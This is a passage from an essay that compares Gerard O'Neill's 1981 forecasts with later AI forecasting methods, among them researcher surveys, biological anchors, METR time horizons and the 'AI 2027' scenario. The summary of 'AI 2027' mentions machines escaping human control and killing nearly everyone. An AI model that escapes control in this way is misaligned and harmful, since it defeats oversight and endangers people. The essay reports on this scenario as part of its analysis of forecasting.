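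O'Neill didn't apply these numbers to everyday objects. Manning notes that the people of 2081 have digital cameras that can store a hundred photographs. The suitcase-sized computer in the same book could store 160 million photographs of five megabytes each. O'Neill was right that people would buy computers for themselves, but Manning thinks he failed to grasp how constantly they would be connected to the internet, and Carney doubts that he could have foreseen what social media would do to the United States.

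Other forecasts for 2081 can only be checked by comparing progress so far with the pace they require. To reach $1 million, average family income had to grow by 3.8 percent a year, which would have brought it to about $124,000 in 2024. It was roughly $140,000. Income is therefore ahead of O'Neill's forecast if his $1 million includes inflation, but far behind if it doesn't, because income after inflation has grown by only a little over 1 percent a year. O'Neill expected energy use per person to rise sixfold, but in the United States it has fallen since 1981. Hyperloop One, the best-known company trying to build the kind of vacuum train he forecast, carried two passengers on a short test track in 2020 and closed at the end of 2023.

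### Machine intelligence

O'Neill predicted that the computers of 2081 would still lack true intelligence and creativity. An early challenge to that prediction came in July 2025, when experimental systems from Google DeepMind and OpenAI each solved five of the six problems on that year's International Mathematical Olympiad, a gold-medal score. The problems are new each year and require full written proofs, so neither system could look up the answers.

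If a person had done this work, few people would hesitate to call it creative. On the ordinary meaning of the words, O'Neill's prediction had therefore failed by 2026, 55 years before 2081. Someone could still defend it by saying that true intelligence requires understanding or consciousness, and that a proof shows neither, but then it is hard to see what would count against the prediction, even in 2081.

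He was closer to the truth about why AI was difficult. He told Bateman that its supporters had achieved much less in 25 years than they had advertised, and that machines would have to imitate the brain's ability to associate one thing with another, which serial computers could not do well. He expected exciting developments within fifty years but said he would be surprised if they came from classical computer design. Today's systems learn associations from examples and run on chips that do thousands of calculations at once. But those chips are still digital, and O'Neill had thought that a machine working in bits was the wrong place to start.

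The hardest part of making Arthur, the robot butler, has turned out to be different from what O'Neill expected. Ordinary software can now converse with strangers, but a dependable body is still hard to build and control. When the robotics company 1X began taking orders for a household humanoid in October 2025, it said its staff could steer the robot remotely through chores it had not yet learned.

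### Two ways of keeping score

Luu's low scores are partly a result of his rules. Holden Karnofsky, then co-head of the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, judged past futurists less harshly in 2022, calling their overall record "fine". He was answering people who dismiss all long-range forecasting because of its supposedly terrible record. At his request, Arb Research searched the nonfiction of three science fiction writers, Isaac Asimov, Arthur C. Clarke and Robert Heinlein, and scored hundreds of predictions. Karnofsky looked mainly at those that reached at least thirty years ahead. Asimov and Clarke got about half right and Heinlein about 35 percent, though Karnofsky found Asimov's correct predictions much more impressive than Clarke's.

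Luu objected that this verdict depends on generous scoring. Arb had put ambiguous predictions and near misses in one category, which Karnofsky excluded from his percentages. Luu thought Karnofsky should have excluded only the ambiguous predictions, because a near miss is still a miss. A forecaster with ten clear hits, ten clear misses and ten near misses, for example, scores 50 percent under Karnofsky's rule and 33 percent under Luu's.

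Luu also thought many of the hits were too vague to count. One was a string of questions about what computers might do to professional sport, and others said only that something "may well" happen. He conceded that the three writers would still do much better than the futurists he had graded himself, even on a stricter count. So the two men disagree less about Asimov than about whether to call a record with so many loose predictions "fine".

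O'Neill's score depends heavily on which rule is used. His space predictions fail under both, because nothing close to a colony has been built in orbit. Under Luu's rule, there is almost nothing else to count. A more generous grader could add the electronic books, the home computers and the low voltages, and O'Neill might then score about as well as Asimov.

However, counting early arrivals unfairly favours O'Neill. If something he described for 2081 is already on sale, a grader can mark it as a hit, but if it doesn't exist yet, it has another 55 years to appear. Hits therefore accumulate before misses. One of the few early misses is the Soviet Union, which survives in O'Neill's 2081 but broke up in 1991. An early arrival can also be a mistake about timing. Dixon predicted that digital cameras would rival film by 2020, and Luu marked this correct as written but complained that cameras had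 got there long before. O'Neill's electronic books similarly deserve credit for the direction of change but very little for its speed.

### Why space failed and computers did not

Luu explains O'Neill's record by arguing that O'Neill reversed his predecessors' errors and so overshot on space. Some of O'Neill's other forecasts fit this explanation. He thought earlier prophets had predicted too much political change, and he had the Soviet Union lasting ninety years longer than it did. He thought scientists expected too many breakthroughs, and he ruled out creative machines. His figures for computer memory do not fit, because he set them far below the trend even though he thought prophets had underrated technology. The order of events is also a difficulty for Luu's explanation, because O'Neill had been working on space colonies since 1969. His reading of old forecasts may have given him arguments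 for a conclusion he had already reached.

Biotechnology doesn't fit the pattern neatly either. O'Neill left it out of his five drivers, perhaps because he was afraid to predict breakthroughs, though the breakthrough had already happened. Scientists had been moving genes between organisms since 1973, and the biotechnology company Genentech had sold shares to the public in 1980. American regulators approved insulin from engineered bacteria in 1982. By O'Neill's own advice to trust straightforward development, biology should have been on the list. He seems to have noticed the omission quickly, because his 1983 book included genetic engineering.

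The size of the investment needed before anyone could use a technology better explains which of O'Neill's forecasts came true, though this is only an inference from his argument about adoption. People bought electronic readers, speakers and home computers one at a time, while colonies, power satellites and vacuum trains needed a government or a very large investor to commit billions first. The same reasoning would have led to the right forecast for ground-based solar power, which O'Neill got wrong, although subsidies in Germany and elsewhere did a lot to bring the price down.

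People's freedom to buy only partly explains which forecasts came true. O'Neill told Bateman that family aircraft might become as big a market as cars had been sixty years earlier, and nothing stops a family with enough money from buying one. But American manufacturers delivered nearly 18,000 light aircraft in 1978 and have never come close to that number since. Individual choice helps only if the product is also cheap and useful enough. Most of O'Neill's correct forecasts also depend on microchips, whose price fell for decades, while the wrong ones involve moving heavy things at high speed. With so few cases, it is hard to tell how much of his success came from people's freedom to buy and how much from the falling price of chips.

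## Later methods of forecasting AI compared with O'Neill's

Most people who forecast AI today ask when machines will be able to do the work that people now do, which is a narrower question than O'Neill's. They usually answer with percentages, whereas O'Neill ranked his drivers of change by how sure he was of each and treated wild cards separately. Several also publish corrections every few months.

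### Surveys of AI researchers

The simplest method is to ask the people who build the systems. In 2016, 2022 and 2023, AI Impacts, a research group that studies how AI may develop, surveyed researchers who publish at leading AI conferences. Some participants received several years and estimated the chance that AI would reach a milestone by each one. Others received several probabilities and, for each, estimated the year by which AI would have that chance of reaching the milestone. The main milestone was "high-level machine intelligence", which means AI that can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, without their help.

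The combined answers in 2023 gave this milestone a 10 percent chance by 2027 and a 50 percent chance by 2047, if nothing disrupts science. In the 2022 survey, the 50 percent date was 2060. The experts probably don't hold these dates very firmly, since they moved one by 13 years between surveys, though ChatGPT's release in that time was a good reason to reconsider.

The wording of the question matters even more. The survey also asked when machines could do every occupation better and more cheaply than people, and the 50 percent date for that was 2116, 69 years after the date for every task. The two dates should be nearly the same, because a machine that can do every task can do every job. Perhaps the word "occupation" makes people think of employers, customers and regulators, although the question is only about what machines could do. O'Neill first asked what was possible, and then separately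 asked who would have to agree to it.

O'Neill also believed that scientists overrate breakthroughs, which would be a reason to make the researchers' dates later, but the early evidence favours making them earlier. In 2023 the researchers gave at least even odds that AI could build a payment-processing website by 2028, and coding agents could do this well before then. A survey improves on O'Neill's method by showing how much informed people disagree. But it collects their answers without their reasoning, so nobody can check a respondent's date the way an engineer can check O'Neill's vacuum train.

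### Biological anchors

In 2020 Ajeya Cotra, then a researcher at Open Philanthropy, modeled when somebody could afford to train "transformative" AI, meaning AI that changes the world about as much as the Industrial Revolution did. Her model uses biology to estimate how much compute, or calculation, the training would take. A human brain may perform about 10^15 operations a second, which comes to 10^24 over the billion seconds or so that a person takes to grow up. Cotra calls this the "lifetime" anchor. Her "evolution" anchor, about 10^41 operations, is a rough total for all the nervous systems in the evolutionary history that led to humans. She gave most of the weight to estimates between these two, based on how much training a neural network roughly the size of the brain might need.

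Cotra then projected how fast better algorithms would reduce the compute required, how fast the cost of each operation would fall, and how much more companies would spend on a single training run. The forecast date is the first year when that spending could buy the required compute. Because she entered the compute requirement as a range, the model gives a probability for each year. Karnofsky summarised the result as a more than 10 percent chance of transformative AI by 2036, about 50 percent by 2055 and about 80 percent by 2100. In 2022 Cotra moved her own median from about 2050 to about 2040.

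O'Neill worked in much the same way when he took a physical limit and judged from history how fast people would approach it. But Cotra wrote down each assumption separately, so a critic can change one and rerun the model. A critic can't do this with O'Neill's forecast for computer memory, because the passage that Luu quotes gives no growth rate.

Luu criticizes the model's assumptions about the price of chips, which strongly affect its forecast. He reports that the model's probability of transformative AI is 34 percent if chips stop getting cheaper after 2025 and 88 percent if compute is free. The report uses a millionfold improvement, with ten-thousandfold as the cautious figure, and Luu thinks both are guesses by someone without deep knowledge of semiconductors. In his view, a percentage calculated from a guess deserves no more trust than a guessed percentage, and may deserve less because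 the calculation hides how uncertain the guess was.

Karnofsky defended such forecasts on the grounds that the people behind them had spent thousands of hours on the evidence and had trained themselves to give probabilities that match how often things happen. This doesn't help much if the hardware figure is wrong. A better reply is that, by Luu's own numbers, the model still gives transformative AI a 34 percent chance with no further progress in hardware. The case for taking it seriously therefore doesn't depend on the disputed trend, though the dates do. Luu considers even 34 percent too high without a stronger argument. His complaint mainly weakens the precise years, and Cotra's ten-year revision after only two years suggests that they deserved little trust.

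### Time horizons and the capabilities index

In 2025 METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, introduced a measure based on how long tasks take people rather than on an estimate of the brain. METR times skilled people on a set of software tasks. AI systems then attempt the same tasks, and METR fits a curve showing how each system's success rate falls as the tasks take people longer. A system's time horizon is the task length at which its curve crosses 50 percent. A forecaster can plot these horizons against the systems' release dates and extend the line, which is the same method of trend extrapolation that O'Neill used for family income.

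Its great advantage is that errors show up quickly. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) describes a forecast she made in January 2026, when the longest measured horizon was about five hours. Horizons had been doubling a little less than twice a year, which pointed to just under 20 hours by December. She guessed 24 hours, with a one-in-five chance of more than about 40. By early March, METR had measured about 12 hours for Anthropic's next model, Claude Opus 4.6, and she had decided her forecast was much too low. However, the 95 percent confidence interval for that measurement ran from 5.3 to 66 hours, because METR had few tasks long enough to test the model properly.

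*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) updated METR's measurements in November. The update added much longer and more open-ended tasks, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Some abilities are still improving exponentially, but models do worse on work that calls for judgement. When METR asked models to design new tests for AI, its staff found none of the designs useful.

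Even on software tasks, a steady doubling time doesn't necessarily mean steady progress. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, recalculated the horizons from 228 tasks and 26 AI systems. He found that tasks taking people half an hour are hardly more difficult for AI than tasks taking two minutes. Raising a system's horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, found that the doubling time is more reliable than the horizons themselves. Allowing for errors in the human times changed the doubling time by less than 10 percent, but the horizons could be off by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

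A more serious objection is that success on test tasks may not carry over to ordinary work. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared horizons extrapolated from METR's chart with OpenAI's and Google's reports of AI use inside their own companies. At an 80 percent success rate, the extrapolated horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's and 41 times as long as Google's. Some of the gap probably comes from the choice of tasks, since tests need clear instructions and definite answers, which office work often lacks. The companies' figures are more relevant to forecasting when AI will replace researchers.

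The Epoch Capabilities Index, from the research group Epoch AI, combines many benchmarks into one score instead of measuring in hours. It uses the pattern of results to estimate the difficulty of each test and the ability of each model together. The AI Futures Project, a small forecasting group, included the index in a model it described in August in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), using a level of 161 and growth of 15 points a year. Progress inside Anthropic may be faster. The company scores its models on an internal version of the index, and METR estimated that their yearly gain rose from about 15 points to about 29 around October 2025, as the Chinese news site 凤凰网 reported in *前OpenAI研究员改口* (2026). Under other assumptions about how hard the tests are, METR found a speed-up of 1.1 to 2.9 times. The index covers more abilities than the time horizon does, but its points mean little by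 themselves, and nobody knows what score a model would need to run a laboratory.

### "AI 2027" and the speed-up of research

The forecast most like O'Neill's book is "AI 2027", a scenario published in April 2025 by the AI Futures Project, which former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo leads. The group published research papers alongside the story, much as O'Neill followed his visitor's letters with commentary. The story follows a fictional company, OpenBrain, almost month by month. OpenBrain automates its programming early in 2027, then uses AI to improve AI, and has machines far beyond human ability by the end of the year. In one ending, the machines escape human control and kill nearly everyone.

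The scenario also gives numbers for specific dates, and Lifland and Kokotajlo, who helped write it, check them. Their *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) compared actual progress on each measure with the scenario's predictions, and found in February that progress was at about 65 percent of the predicted pace. They later raised this to about 75 percent. O'Neill, by contrast, told Bateman in 1984 that his view of when colonies might come hadn't changed in fifteen years.

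In August the group behind the scenario said its biggest error was predicting that public concern about AI would rise, since a survey it had chosen as a measure showed no increase. China also had not combined its AI projects as the scenario describes. AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* reports that volunteers who made forecasts for 2025 in a separate survey were about right on benchmarks but overestimated how prominent an issue AI would be for the public. These are only a few cases, but they fit O'Neill's claim that prophets expect too much social and political change.

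The group prefers a simple way to date the full automation of coding. It takes the factor by which AI speeds up programmers, subtracts one to get the gain, and assumes that the gain doubles at a steady rate. In August Kokotajlo put the current factor at 2, the doubling time at five months and the factor needed for full automation at 20. The gain must then grow from 1 to 19, which takes a little over four doublings, or 21 months, and gives a date of about May 2028. If the current factor is only 1.2, the date is a year later. If the factor is 2 but the gain takes ten months to double, the date is early 2030. The full model is more complicated, and the group also uses company revenue and METR's horizons to estimate the date.

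These dates have moved a lot in one year. In April, AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) brought Kokotajlo's median for automated coding forward from late 2029 to mid-2028. In November, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) went further in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, saying they now expect a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027 unless companies or governments deliberately slow AI development. By this they mean AI so good that a company would rather lose all its human researchers than give it up.

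Their main reason was METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). According to Lifland and colleagues, METR estimated that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as in the past, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times, and guessed that AI accounted for perhaps 80 percent of the acceleration. Lifland's group inferred that AI alone was speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7. Less than three months earlier, even the most aggressive version of the group's model had put the chance of so large a speed-up by November at under 4 percent.

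Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, estimates that research labour would have to speed up about tenfold to double overall AI progress. Better software is only one source of progress, alongside bigger training runs, so software would have to improve two to three times as fast. Researchers also need compute for their experiments. If labour and experiments matter equally, labour must speed up by the square of the software speed-up, or four to nine times. Her estimate is higher because ideas also get harder to find. Anthropic's staff informally report a speed-up of about twelve times.

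That agreement offers limited reassurance, because people are poor judges of their own productivity and Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic has also shared a graph of how far it has automated its research and development tasks. Lifland and colleagues extended that trend and projected a superhuman AI researcher in late 2027, without counting any extra speed-up from the automation itself.

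O'Neill could have considered this kind of feedback, since the statistician I. J. Good had described in 1965 how machines might design better machines. Luu, Bloomfield and Manning don't mention such feedback in their accounts of *2081*, and O'Neill's forecast left little room for it because he ruled out true machine intelligence. The Primans' self-copying probes come closest, but O'Neill imagined them serving their makers' purposes for millions of years, an assumption that "AI 2027" calls into question.

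### Expert panels and the five-year limit

In a forecasting panel, organizers ask a chosen group precise questions and score the answers once the outcomes are known. The Forecasting Research Institute recruits both AI specialists and "superforecasters", people with unusually good records in earlier tournaments. In its 2022 tournament on existential risk, participants forecast alone, argued in teams and then revised their numbers. The superforecasters gave AI about a 2 percent chance of winning gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and the specialists about 9 percent. AI did so in July 2025. Both groups had also underestimated progress on several standard benchmarks, which matters because one surprise isn't enough to show that someone's probabilities are badly calibrated.

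In 2025 the institute started a panel that questions several hundred specialists repeatedly over three years. In an early round, the median specialist expected generative AI to assist with 18 percent of American working hours by 2030, compared with about 4 percent in 2024. This forecast concerns how much people will use AI, which O'Neill would have recognised as a separate question from what AI can do.

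The choice of panel matters because people who volunteer to forecast AI often already have strong opinions about it. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* describes the volunteers in the 2025 survey as mostly junior people with some experience of AI. Half of them expected AI to surpass people at every task by 2030. They were roughly right about one year of benchmark scores, but that is weak evidence about whether they are right about 2030.

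The psychologist Philip Tetlock, a co-founder of the institute, had earlier followed 284 experts for about two decades and scored their political and economic forecasts. He found that their accuracy fell towards chance for forecasts about five years ahead. If the same limit applied to technology, O'Neill's hundred-year forecast would have been hopeless, and the researchers' estimate of 2047 would be of very little use.

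Technical trends may be easier to forecast than political events. A political forecast's accuracy often depends on a single event, such as the start of the Arab Spring, which required coincidences nobody could have foreseen. The price of computing reflects the work of many thousands of engineers, so one failed project barely changes it. Luu also thinks that predicting whether a trend will continue is easier than answering many of the questions Tetlock asked.

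But small errors in a growth rate compound. With the four-month doubling time that Newsroom America gives for METR's chart, horizons would double 15 times in five years. If the true doubling time is 10 percent longer, the forecast would be about 2.6 times too high. Over O'Neill's hundred years, the difference between his rate of memory growth and Moore's compounded to a factor of 11 million. Politics can also interrupt a technical trend, through export controls or a pause in development. The AI Futures Project forecasts what will happen if AI advances as fast as is technically feasible, so it leaves out politics, where Tetlock's finding applies best.

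### How the methods compare

| Method | How far ahead | Quantity forecast | Stated uncertainty | How errors come to light | Does AI speed up research? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| O'Neill (1981) | 100 years | Technologies and daily life | Drivers ranked; wild cards kept apart | Later graders, such as Luu | Not in reviewers' accounts |
| Researcher surveys | Up to a century or more | Dates of milestones | Probabilities | Repeat surveys | Up to each respondent |
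| Biological anchors | To 2100 | When enough compute is affordable | Probabilities | Critics rerun the model | No |
| Time horizon | Months to a few years | Length of tasks | Confidence intervals | Tests of new models | Only as far as the trend already shows it |
| Capabilities index | Months to a few years | Combined benchmark score | Confidence intervals | Tests of new models | Only as far as the trend already shows it |
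| "AI 2027" and updates | Mostly under ten years | Events, then dates of milestones | Probabilities in the updates | The authors grade themselves | Yes, centrally |
| Expert panels | One year to several decades | Specific events and amounts | Probabilities | Scoring at the deadline | Up to each forecaster |

The newer methods make forecasting mistakes far easier to find than O'Neill's did, but most of them cover less of the world. The time horizon and the capabilities index measure only AI. "AI 2027" also covers chips, spying and relations with China, but the group's model leaves out the automation of chip research, which Lifland corrects for by judgement. O'Neill considered computers together with energy, automation and communications. AI forecasters now have good reason to do the same, because data centres need so much electricity.

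O'Neill started with a long review of why earlier forecasters failed, but none of these methods does. Karnofsky commissioned such a review only in 2022, after Cotra had built her model. Adoption also gets less attention than capability. The AI Futures Project's revenue method measures what customers will pay for, but it doesn't distinguish a tool that one programmer can start using today from a system that needs a regulator's approval. O'Neill's argument about who has to agree, though crude, does distinguish them.

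O'Neill's book also describes what an ordinary day would be like after the changes it predicts, which a median date does not. It gives the reasoning behind the description, so a reader who doubts the domed town can reject it and accept the rest.
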